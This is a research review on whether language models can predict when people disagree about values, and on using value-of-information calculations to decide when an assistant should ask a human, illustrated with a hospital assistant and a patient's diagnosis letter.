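If people split 90/10, guessing equal shares is off by 0.4. A model that predicts 70/30 is off by 0.2 and scores 50. (Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average error of the equal-shares guess across a whole collection, because that guess has no error at all on an evenly split question.)

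The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than guessing equal shares. More time to reason brought no meaningful improvement. Scores rose with model size and were closely related to general knowledge, so newer models are probably better. Claude Opus 4.6's error in the Pew test would convert to a score of about 48 under the simple formula, although that test is narrower because it uses only one economic survey.

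For finding contested questions, a model's average score matters less than which questions it gets wrong. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered scores once the entropy of people's answers passed about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Their analysis suggests that tuning helps overall but also makes models assign too much probability to one answer. However, they read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters and asked the tuned models to state percentages, so some of the difference may come from the method.

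Stated percentages can also be too even. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested three models on the World Values Survey. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.766, while the models' stated percentages had an entropy between 0.83 and 0.87, so the models overstated the disagreement. Almost even percentages can still score well if a country's answers happen to be spread almost evenly. This was the case for Mongolia, which ranked second of 66 countries and regions in how well it matched one model's stated percentages, though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

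A better test is whether a model predicts more disagreement on questions where people disagree more. Ni and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of annotators who give one of two labels. The variance is 0.25 for an even split and 0.16 for an 80/20 split, whichever label has the majority. This measure suits a system that only has to decide whether to ask, because a prediction of 80/20 when the true split is 20/80 still gets the amount of disagreement right, even though it gets the majority wrong.

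Researchers compared how well ordinary assistants and reasoning models predict disagreement among annotators judging hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the examples that divided annotators most, the reasoning models predicted the split better in 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer didn't significantly help, but asking the ordinary assistants to reason step by step did. A plausible explanation is that training on problems with a single right answer teaches a model to look for one everywhere.

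Sharp disputes are hard to predict, even with models built to do so. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted how much people's ratings of offensive language would vary, and their predictions correlated moderately with the actual variation. Their models often underestimated disagreement on items where annotators held opposite views, which are the items most important for a system to find.

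### Six experts and twelve interviews

A model can also match people's average judgment without being unsure about the same cases they are. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used twelve two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, chose the values that mattered most to each person from a standard list of ten, such as security and benevolence. The experts often disagreed, and their agreement was 0.389 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

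Four open models did the same task under eight combinations of prompt wording and ways of dividing the transcript. Kostina and colleagues treated the variation across these runs as the model's uncertainty and compared it with the variation among the experts.

Three of the four models came close to the experts' average judgments. The similarity between a model's average and the experts' was 0.833 for Qwen, 0.817 for Mistral and 0.795 for Llama, where 1 means the same proportions. The models matched the experts' pattern of uncertainty less well. The rank correlation between how much a model varied on each value and how much the experts disagreed about it was 0.457 for Qwen, the best of the four, and 0.379 for Mistral, where 1 means the same ranking.

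The fourth model, a small version of DeepSeek, varied almost exactly as much as the experts did, but its pattern of variation matched theirs the least. So a developer can't fix the problem just by making a model less confident, because it may become less confident about the wrong questions.

The study included only twelve interviews, and the experts disagreed about what someone else values, not about what anyone ought to do. The study also tested how rewording the prompt changed the models' answers, instead of asking the models to predict the experts' disagreement. The results from the Pew questions suggest that asking directly might have worked better.

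### Saying that a question is contested

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested in *CLASH* whether models would identify ambiguous cases. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas and wrote descriptions of characters with particular values. The model had to say whether a character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". In some descriptions the character gave equal weight to two conflicting values, so the right answer was "ambiguous". In others the character recognised both values but put one first.

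| Model | Correct when the values weigh equally | Correct when one value comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.9% | 85.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12.5% | 97.0% |

Random guessing would get 33% in either column. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1 did worse on the balanced cases because they nearly always picked a side. Some models used phrases like "might be acceptable" in their reasoning but still gave a firm answer. All these models now have successors. The test also concerns one torn person rather than a divided population, so it is closer to testing whether a model can recognise a hard choice than a public dispute.

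Models can also label too many questions ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found this in many of the models it asked to classify questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. Adding background passages made the models more likely to answer "unambiguous", apparently because the passages made a question look answerable. The study covered questions with several possible meanings, not disputes about values, but it shows how much a model's verdict can depend on how someone asks for it.

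Models can agree on questions that people dispute, so using disagreement among models to find contested questions can miss some of them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) chose its ethical dilemmas with this method, counting a dilemma as controversial if three AI judges differed enough about it. *MillStone* (2025) measured which side models took on controversial issues. On 26 of them, about a quarter, almost all the models gave the same pattern of answers. On 21 of those, nearly every response supported the same side, so a panel of these models would have classed them as settled.

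### Acting accordingly

In the kidney study mentioned earlier, models could avoid taking sides by choosing to flip a coin, but they rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting people's further decisions from 45% to 66%. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they still missed most of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because one person's hesitation is hard to predict. Two simple classifiers trained on the same decisions were right about as often as the best language model. But a model that hesitates in the wrong places would still ask many needless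 questions and fail to ask important ones.

A model that can recognise a dispute may still not act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models rarely asked for clarification when just told to answer, although they could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with opinions when they had models predict how people in a particular country would answer. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model predicted would be most common differed from the one it was most likely to give itself. Their remedy blends the percentages from the model's predictions and its own answers into one set, which describes the model more faithfully but doesn't change how it answers.

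When a user only wants information, a model can respond to a dispute by setting out the main views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to do. A cautious, politically centrist answer is not a substitute. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. Setting out the views helps less when a system has to act, because it must either include the diagnosis in the letter to the patient or leave it out.

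### Lists of topics and published guidance

A developer could avoid relying on a model's judgment by writing a list of contested topics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes close to this. Its filter prompts a language model with examples such as abortion, gun control and immigration to judge whether a new topic is both controversial and clearly divided between left and right in US or Western politics. The filter excludes regional conflicts that don't fit this divide.

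Filtering for questions with an obvious left and right makes sense for a project about political bias, but it would probably reject the question of what to tell a dying patient. A list of topics also can't separate in-vitro fertilisation from destroying the leftover embryos, or include disputes that haven't started yet.

In their published guidance, developers mostly ask models to use judgment instead. In an update to its Model Spec, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, listed principles from sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). Its replacement relies more on character. Anthropic says in its summary that it wants Claude to show good judgment, "including in the context of moral uncertainty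 and disagreement".

Both statements describe how a model should behave once it recognises a question as sensitive or disputed. A model that mistakes a disputed question for a settled one could follow either statement and still take a side.

### When written principles conflict

Principles might help models recognise which choices people would dispute, because people may well disagree about a choice when principles conflict over it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how often principles conflict, using 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two collections of human judgments about which of two AI answers was better or safer. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one each principle favoured, if either.

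The principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs. On the rest, either at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, or no principle favoured either. When principles conflict, the annotator decides which one to follow, and the data record only the chosen answer. In Anthropic's collection, annotators sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often with being helpful or protecting free speech, though they didn't side with any principle every time. This part of the collection was about avoiding harm, which may explain the order.

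Even when the principles agreed, annotators chose the answer the principles opposed in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's collection and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some may be, but in other cases GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle, or the annotator may have had a good reason that the principles didn't cover.

Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how strongly each annotator or model favoured them, then counted the pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite orders. On Anthropic's collection, reward models that they trained on the human choices ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs differently from the annotators. A Llama model and a Mistral model trained using such reward models differed from the annotators on 71% and 44% of the pairs, slightly more than before the training. So a company may write the principles, but annotators decide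 which take priority when they conflict, and the final model may prioritise them differently.

The big advantage of using conflicts between principles as a warning sign is that it doesn't require a survey. But flagging 15–20% of answers would be far too many for everyday work, and the rate depends on the list of principles. Adding principles tends to create more conflicts, and leaving one out can hide a dispute.

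### Options that nobody has been asked about

No polls exist on a really new option, so a model has to identify the considerations the option raises and then predict how people will weigh them. The simulated copy of a dead person raises questions about consent, grief, the privacy of people who wrote to her, and whether the program deceives its users. People have argued about each of these in other settings, and a model can extrapolate from those arguments.

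*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) separates finding the relevant considerations from weighing them, and models may be weak at both. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 82% of the models' mentions but 35% of people's. A model that draws on so few values could easily overlook the one people disagree about. In the experiment on digital recreation, for instance, a model that considered only consent would have predicted too little disagreement.

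Weighing considerations is difficult even when they are obvious. In the kidney study, most models agreed with people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first when nothing else differed. When the two considerations conflicted, people tended to put age first, but many models put drinking first. If models combine familiar considerations differently from people, we should be somewhat skeptical of their predictions about new combinations.

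A model could also make the opposite error and assume that anything new and morally serious must be divisive, though human cloning is not.

### A test on later issues

Good results on old surveys can't show whether a model extrapolates or remembers. A convincing test would use issues that arose after its training data ended:

1. Choose a model with a known cutoff date and give it no access to the web.
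2. Have people who don't work on the model collect choices that became possible only after that date. Include some that look alarming but probably trouble nobody, and some that look routine but may not be.
3. Record the model's predicted split for each choice, and whether it calls the choice contested, before anyone runs a survey.
4. Explain the facts to a large sample of people and ask whether each option is acceptable. Ask some of them again later, to separate lasting disagreement from guesses.
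5. Compare the model with simple alternatives, such as a novelty detector, the split on the most similar old issue, and other people's guesses.
6. Give the model tasks in which the same choices come up, and count how often it stops to ask.

The fourth step matters because people who have just heard of something may answer almost at random, which looks like a dispute. Since every choice in the test is new, the model also has to be compared with the novelty detector. If the detector did as well, the model would have shown no special ability to recognise disputes.

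No published study appears to have done all this, but a few have done parts of it. Russo and colleagues used dilemmas that people posted after the GPT models' cutoff, so the cases were new, but they involved familiar kinds of disputes, such as quarrels about weddings and money. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) used models to fill in missing survey answers, and some of its surveys took place after one model's cutoff in June 2024. But the German questions it used from 2025 had also appeared in 2021. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) included GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended four months before the survey it had to predict was published, and checked whether the models were reproducing memorized figures. However, people have long debated climate policy and written a great deal about it.

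Researchers could also train a model only on text from before 1978, when the first baby conceived by in-vitro fertilisation was born, and ask it how Americans would come to feel about the procedure and about destroying leftover embryos. They could then check its answers against existing polls. A failure would prove little, because the model would have much less text to learn from than a current one. But if it predicted wide acceptance of the procedure and an almost even split over the embryos, the prediction could not have come from polls in its training data.

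## When is a doubt about values worth a question to a human?

A hospital assistant should ask a human about a disputed value question when the answer could change what it does, and when that change matters enough to justify the interruption. It may correctly predict that people disagree strongly about who should control what a dying patient hears, but it doesn't need to ask about that if it is only choosing a time for her next scan.

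### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists use the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it:

value of information = Σ P(answer) × max E[*U*(option) | answer] − max E[*U*(option)]

Here *U* is an option's score, E is the expected value, and "max" picks the best option. The first part averages the best option's expected score after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. The second part is the best expected score the system can get without asking. A question is worth asking if the difference is greater than the burden of asking, measured in the same points.

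Suppose the assistant is arranging a meeting about a patient's test results. It has two hypotheses about values, one that the patient's wishes come first and the other that the family's do. The scores in this example are invented.

| Option | Patient's wishes first | Family's wishes first |
|---|---|---|
| A: invite the daughter | 10 | 6 |
| B: see the patient alone | 5 | 4 |

Inviting the daughter is better under both hypotheses, so the assistant would invite her whichever answer it got. If it gives each hypothesis a 50% chance, inviting her scores 10 half the time and 6 the other half, for an expected value of 8 whether or not it asks first. Asking therefore adds no value, however uncertain the assistant is and however much people disagree.

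Now suppose the assistant can send the patient a letter tonight with her diagnosis (option A), or leave the news for the doctor's next visit (option B). She has asked to know everything, and her family has asked that she not be told. The letter scores 10 if her wishes come first and −20 if the family's do, because nobody can take the news back. Waiting scores 2 either way.

At 80% confidence that the patient's wishes come first, sending the letter would score an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the assistant would send it. If it asked first, it would send the letter 80% of the time and wait the other 20%, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The answer is therefore worth 4.4 points. At 50% confidence, sending the letter would average −5, so the assistant would wait and score 2. Asking first would average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the answer is worth 4.0 points.

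| Confidence in "patient first" | Entropy (bits) | Best choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29 | Send the letter | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.72 | Send the letter | 4.4 |
| 73% | 0.84 | Tie | 5.9 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Wait | 4.0 |
| 20% | 0.72 | Wait | 1.6 |

The assistant is most uncertain at 50%, but it gains more from asking at 80%. Without asking, it would wait at 50%, so a question can only save it from missing a gain of 8 points. At 80% it would send the letter, and a question can save it from losing 22. Asking is most valuable at about 73%, where the two options are tied. Entropy is the same at 80% and 20%, although the answer is almost three times as valuable at 80%. Novelty isn't in the formula. So neither entropy nor novelty is the right trigger for a question, though novelty can be a reason to distrust the probabilities in the formula.

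### Learning more or choosing better

Reward-learning methods often choose questions by information gain, or how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies this to neural-network reward models by choosing the comparison whose answer would reveal the most about the network's weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Reddy and colleagues that also uses novelty, searching in parallel for high uncertainty, high novelty, high reward and low reward.

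Information gain doesn't measure how much an answer would improve the decision. Suppose the assistant is evenly split between two hypotheses about who decides, and evenly split on whether the patient prefers a formal or a friendly tone. Either question would provide one bit of information. But if the right tone is worth 1 point, the answer about tone is worth 0.5 points and the answer about who decides is worth 4. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about learning from an expert's behaviour. A learner that maximises information about the reward may gather data on the exact value of situations even when it already has enough information to avoid them.

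Merker and colleagues had their coffee-carrying robot ask about features that people's demonstrations had neglected. In one simulation, the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table. The robot behaved well even before it asked, because movements that handled the other features well tended to keep the cup low too. Although the robot had been taught little about the height, an answer about it could improve its behaviour only slightly.

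In their follow-up study, Merker and colleagues had the robot use information gain to choose which movements people should compare. Twelve participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under four conditions. Discarding the robot's earlier conclusions about neglected features improved what it learned, as did telling people which feature to focus on. Each change helped more when combined with the other.

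The follow-up also measured how much effort participants had to make. They rated the physical demand of choosing between two movements at 3.8 on a 100-point scale, compared with 31.7 from an earlier group who had to guide the robot's arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was unclear whether choosing took less mental effort.

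One reason to use information gain is that the value of information takes a lot of computation to calculate. The system has to find its best plan for each possible answer to each question it considers. With 20 possible questions and three answers to each, that means solving 60 planning problems before asking anything.

### Clarifying questions from language models

Earlier work on clarifying questions often ignored the stakes. In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) have a model rewrite a user's question in a more specific form. If the rewrite sharply lowers the entropy of the model's word predictions, they treat the question as ambiguous and train the model to ask for clarification. The result depends on what the model has learned, so a question about "the national championship" would count as clear if the model had learned about only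 one. The method also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do, so it would treat a trivia question and a question about a prescription the same way.

Language models make it easier to approximate the full calculation, because they can list possible intentions and simulate answers. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the following procedure:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
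2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that answer.
4. It computes how much the expected score of its best action would rise.
5. It asks the best question if the rise is greater than the cost, and otherwise acts.

They tested this on a game of guessing one of 100 animals, where a correct guess earned 1 point, and on diagnosing one of 15 diseases, where a correct diagnosis earned 10. In the example they describe, each question reduced the score by 0.05 points. Stopping at 90% confidence would have taken 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while their method stopped after eight with the right answer and only 55% confidence. In the medical case, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. Their method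 continued to 13 questions and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, asking 20 questions in every animal game scored slightly higher than the method (14.40 against 14.14). When the penalty rose to 0.05, that policy's score fell to 6.00, while the method scored 9.07.

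The method did worse when the penalty for asking was very high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The model probably overestimated what its questions were worth. Picking the question with the highest estimated value makes this more likely, because the highest of several rough estimates tends to be too high. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, so the calculation was less reliable where mistakes were more serious.

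*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the possibility that a user will correct the system after it acts. One test of its method, REVOIR, used a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences. An agent that always asked satisfied roughly as many, but asked eleven times as many questions. With such examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59%, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

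They also tried replacing the value of information with information gain on ambiguous factual questions. The answers were about as accurate, but the system asked more questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Relying on users to correct mistakes is sensible for a recipe, but a letter to a patient can't be taken back once the patient has read it.

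Giving a model more time to think did not have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning-effort settings above "low", apparently because the extra effort went into composing its answer. Language models played the users in these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but simulated users don't get tired of questions.

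People seem to follow this logic only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 participants to play roles such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. When the list was short, not knowing the customer's taste made participants more likely to recite all of it, but when it was long, they more often asked what the customer wanted.

In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask or act when a friend requested, say, a pot from a closed cabinet. With two cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100, and a third cabinet made no clear difference. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by only about 4.5 points. A system that learned when to ask by imitating these participants would respond mainly to whether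 a request was ambiguous and only slightly to the stakes.

### When every hypothesis shares the same mistake

The formula compares only the hypotheses the system already has. If the same wrong option is best under all of them, the value of asking is zero and the system acts without asking, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

In the meeting example, inviting the daughter was the better choice under both hypotheses. But suppose there is a third view, that the patient needs a chance to speak without her family in the room, under which inviting the daughter scores −20 and seeing the patient alone scores 4. If the assistant gives this view a 10% chance and splits the rest evenly between the other two, inviting the daughter is still the better choice without asking, at 5.2 points against 4.45. But the answer to a question is now worth 2.4 points instead of nothing, even though the assistant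 thinks the third view is probably wrong.

The obvious remedy is to add hypotheses. REVOIR has a language model generate five and lets it replace them as the conversation continues, but this helps only if the model can generate the missing hypothesis. A hospital could also collect hypotheses from patients, relatives and staff before using the assistant, including views that most of them reject.

Open questions can help too. Dong and colleagues restrict questions to a fixed set of answers to keep the calculation manageable. But "Should the patient's wishes or the family's come first?" invites a choice between the two views already on the list, while "Is there anything we should know before this meeting?" could bring up the third. The system can't simulate an answer based on a view that isn't on its list, so its calculation will undervalue the open question. A designer could get around this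 by having the system send people a small random sample of the choices it would otherwise make without asking. If they keep objecting to a choice that every hypothesis favoured, the list is missing something.

### Points that don't compare

The calculation also adds points from one hypothesis to points from another. That is easy when the hypotheses are about facts, because a wrong diagnosis loses the same number of points whichever disease the patient has. But there is no natural way to convert points for respecting the patient's wishes into points for respecting the family's.

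This matters even if everyone agrees about what each hypothesis recommends. We can multiply all the scores under "family first" by the same number without changing which option it favours or the proportions between its scores. At 80% confidence in "patient first", the effect on the value of asking is large:

| Scores under "family first" | Letter | Waiting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
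| As before | −20 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Multiplied by 10 | −200 | 20 | 6.4 |

If asking a question subtracts 1 point, the assistant should act without asking in the first row and ask in the other two. The family's view of the matter does not show which row is right.

A designer could treat the rival views equally by giving every hypothesis the same range, with 0 for its worst option and 1 for its best. But both hypotheses then have the same stakes, so the criterion goes back to measuring uncertainty. The answer is now worth more in the more uncertain case, at 0.5 for 50% confidence compared with 0.2 for 80%.

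In the experiments, researchers set the scale themselves. Dong and colleagues decided that a diagnosis was worth ten animals. A hospital could do the same, but it would have to decide how bad breaking a family's trust is compared with withholding information from a patient, and that is itself a contested value judgment. It would be better to repeat the calculation over the range of scales that informed people accept. The assistant should ask if asking is worthwhile on every scale and act if it is worthwhile on none. When the answer depends on the scale, asking is usually safer, because an unnecessary question does little harm compared with a letter that should not have been sent.

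The burden of asking must be measured on the same scale. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question, but acknowledge that real questions can also annoy people and require sensitive information. The tenth interruption in an hour may disrupt a nurse's work more than the first, and a question may hurt a grieving daughter.

### When answers are unreliable

The worked cases assume that the human's answer is always right. At 80% confidence about the letter, such an answer is worth 4.4 points. The value falls to about 2.2 points if the answer is right 80% of the time, and to less than 0.1 if it is right 60% of the time.

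People's answers to moral questions can change from one day to the next. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated some comparisons between possible kidney recipients across several sessions, varying the order of the patients and their features, and found the answers unstable. A system that treats a person's first reply as final will therefore be too confident.

The wording of a question can affect both the answer and what the system should infer from it. When the robot in the first study by Merker and colleagues named the laptop as its problem, people concentrated on the laptop and were less careful about everything else. The robot learned better partly because it took into account what they were concentrating on. When the researchers made the same assumption about people's attention in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The same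 nurse may also answer "Should we respect her right to know?" differently from "Should we go against her family?" The assistant could try both wordings with different people and treat any difference in their answers as a sign that the wording is affecting them.

Methods that look only one question ahead, such as those of Dong and Nguyen-Hien and their colleagues, can also fail when answers are unreliable. Suppose the assistant is 50% confident and each answer is right 70% of the time. A single answer can raise its confidence in "patient first" only to 70%, just below the 73% at which it would send the letter. That answer can't change the assistant's choice, so it is worth nothing and the assistant never asks. But two independent answers could raise its confidence to about 84%, and together they are worth almost 1 point. Planning several questions ahead would solve this but would take much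 more computation.

### Whom to ask

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study a system that can choose which of several people, called teachers, to ask. At each step, it either takes an action, whose value it can't observe, or asks a teacher which of two items is better. Teachers differ in cost and in reliability, β. The Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the items' scores by β, so a teacher with a high β rarely picks the worse item.

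In one example, professors value three kinds of research paper at 8, 5 and 1 points. A professor with a β of 0.01 would prefer the best kind to the worst only 52% of the time, while one with a β of 50 would practically always prefer it. The method plans several steps ahead and did better than methods that asked questions only during a fixed period.

This makes sense when one answer is right and some people are better at finding it. Freedman and colleagues assume that all the teachers share the same values. They leave disagreement over values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. When people's values differ, the system can't use β to decide whom to believe, because a nurse and a daughter who are both perfectly consistent may give opposite answers.

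A system that wrongly assumes shared values can become certain very quickly. Suppose the assistant is 50% confident about the letter, treats everyone as 90% reliable, and pays 2 points per question. One answer is worth 2.5 points, so it asks the nurse on duty:

- If she says that the patient's wishes come first, its confidence rises to 90%. A second opinion is now worth only 1.3 points, so it sends the letter.
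- If she says that the family's come first, a contradicting second opinion would only return it to 50%, where it would still wait. The second opinion is worth nothing, so it waits.

Either way, it asks one person and then acts with 90% confidence. But if staff are as divided as the Jeddah patients were, whether the patient gets her letter depends on who was on duty.

To avoid this, the assistant needs to include the possibility that people hold different views among its hypotheses. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance to there being a shared answer, which each person reports correctly 90% of the time, and a 30% chance to people being evenly split. Two people would contradict each other 18% of the time if there is a shared answer and 50% of the time if people are split. If the first two replies conflict, the chance that people are split rises from 30% to 54%. The assistant can then treat the conflict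 as evidence of a dispute instead of assuming that one person made a mistake.

Asking several people helps only if they come from the right groups. In Jeddah, 36% of patients but only 7% of health workers supported telling a patient about a poor prognosis. If the assistant asked five health workers, the easiest people to reach in a hospital, there is about a 70% chance that none would support telling the patient, compared with about 11% if it asked five patients. A panel of staff could therefore make the question look settled when the people it most affects are divided. Deciding whose views count is also a value judgment, and the designer has to make it before drawing the sample.

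### Asking for reasons

Asking for reasons can reveal a factual error behind an answer. If a nurse opposes the letter because she believes the patient asked not to know, the assistant can check the notes.

Different reasons can also lead to the same answer. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player might offer a generous share because she values fairness or because she has learned that others expect it. An observer who sees only her offers may be unable to tell which reason she had.

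The researchers tested two ways of finding out, using simulated players. One was to keep playing and accept or reject offers that would reveal more about her. The other was to ask counterfactual questions about what she would have done if things had been different. Both narrowed down the possible explanations, but counterfactuals worked better when only a few questions could be asked. A hospital assistant could likewise ask, "Would you still side with the family if the patient had repeated her request this morning?"

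People sometimes make up a reason after they have decided, unlike simulated players, which always answer according to their programmed values. Their reasons are still useful when they point to something the assistant can check, or to a consideration missing from its list of hypotheses.

Once it is clear that informed people disagree about values, or that no fact settles the question, the assistant should stop collecting opinions and ask for a decision from someone with the authority to make one, such as the hospital's ethics committee. It should also explain how people were divided, so the committee knows it is choosing between competing views and isn't just confirming a fact.
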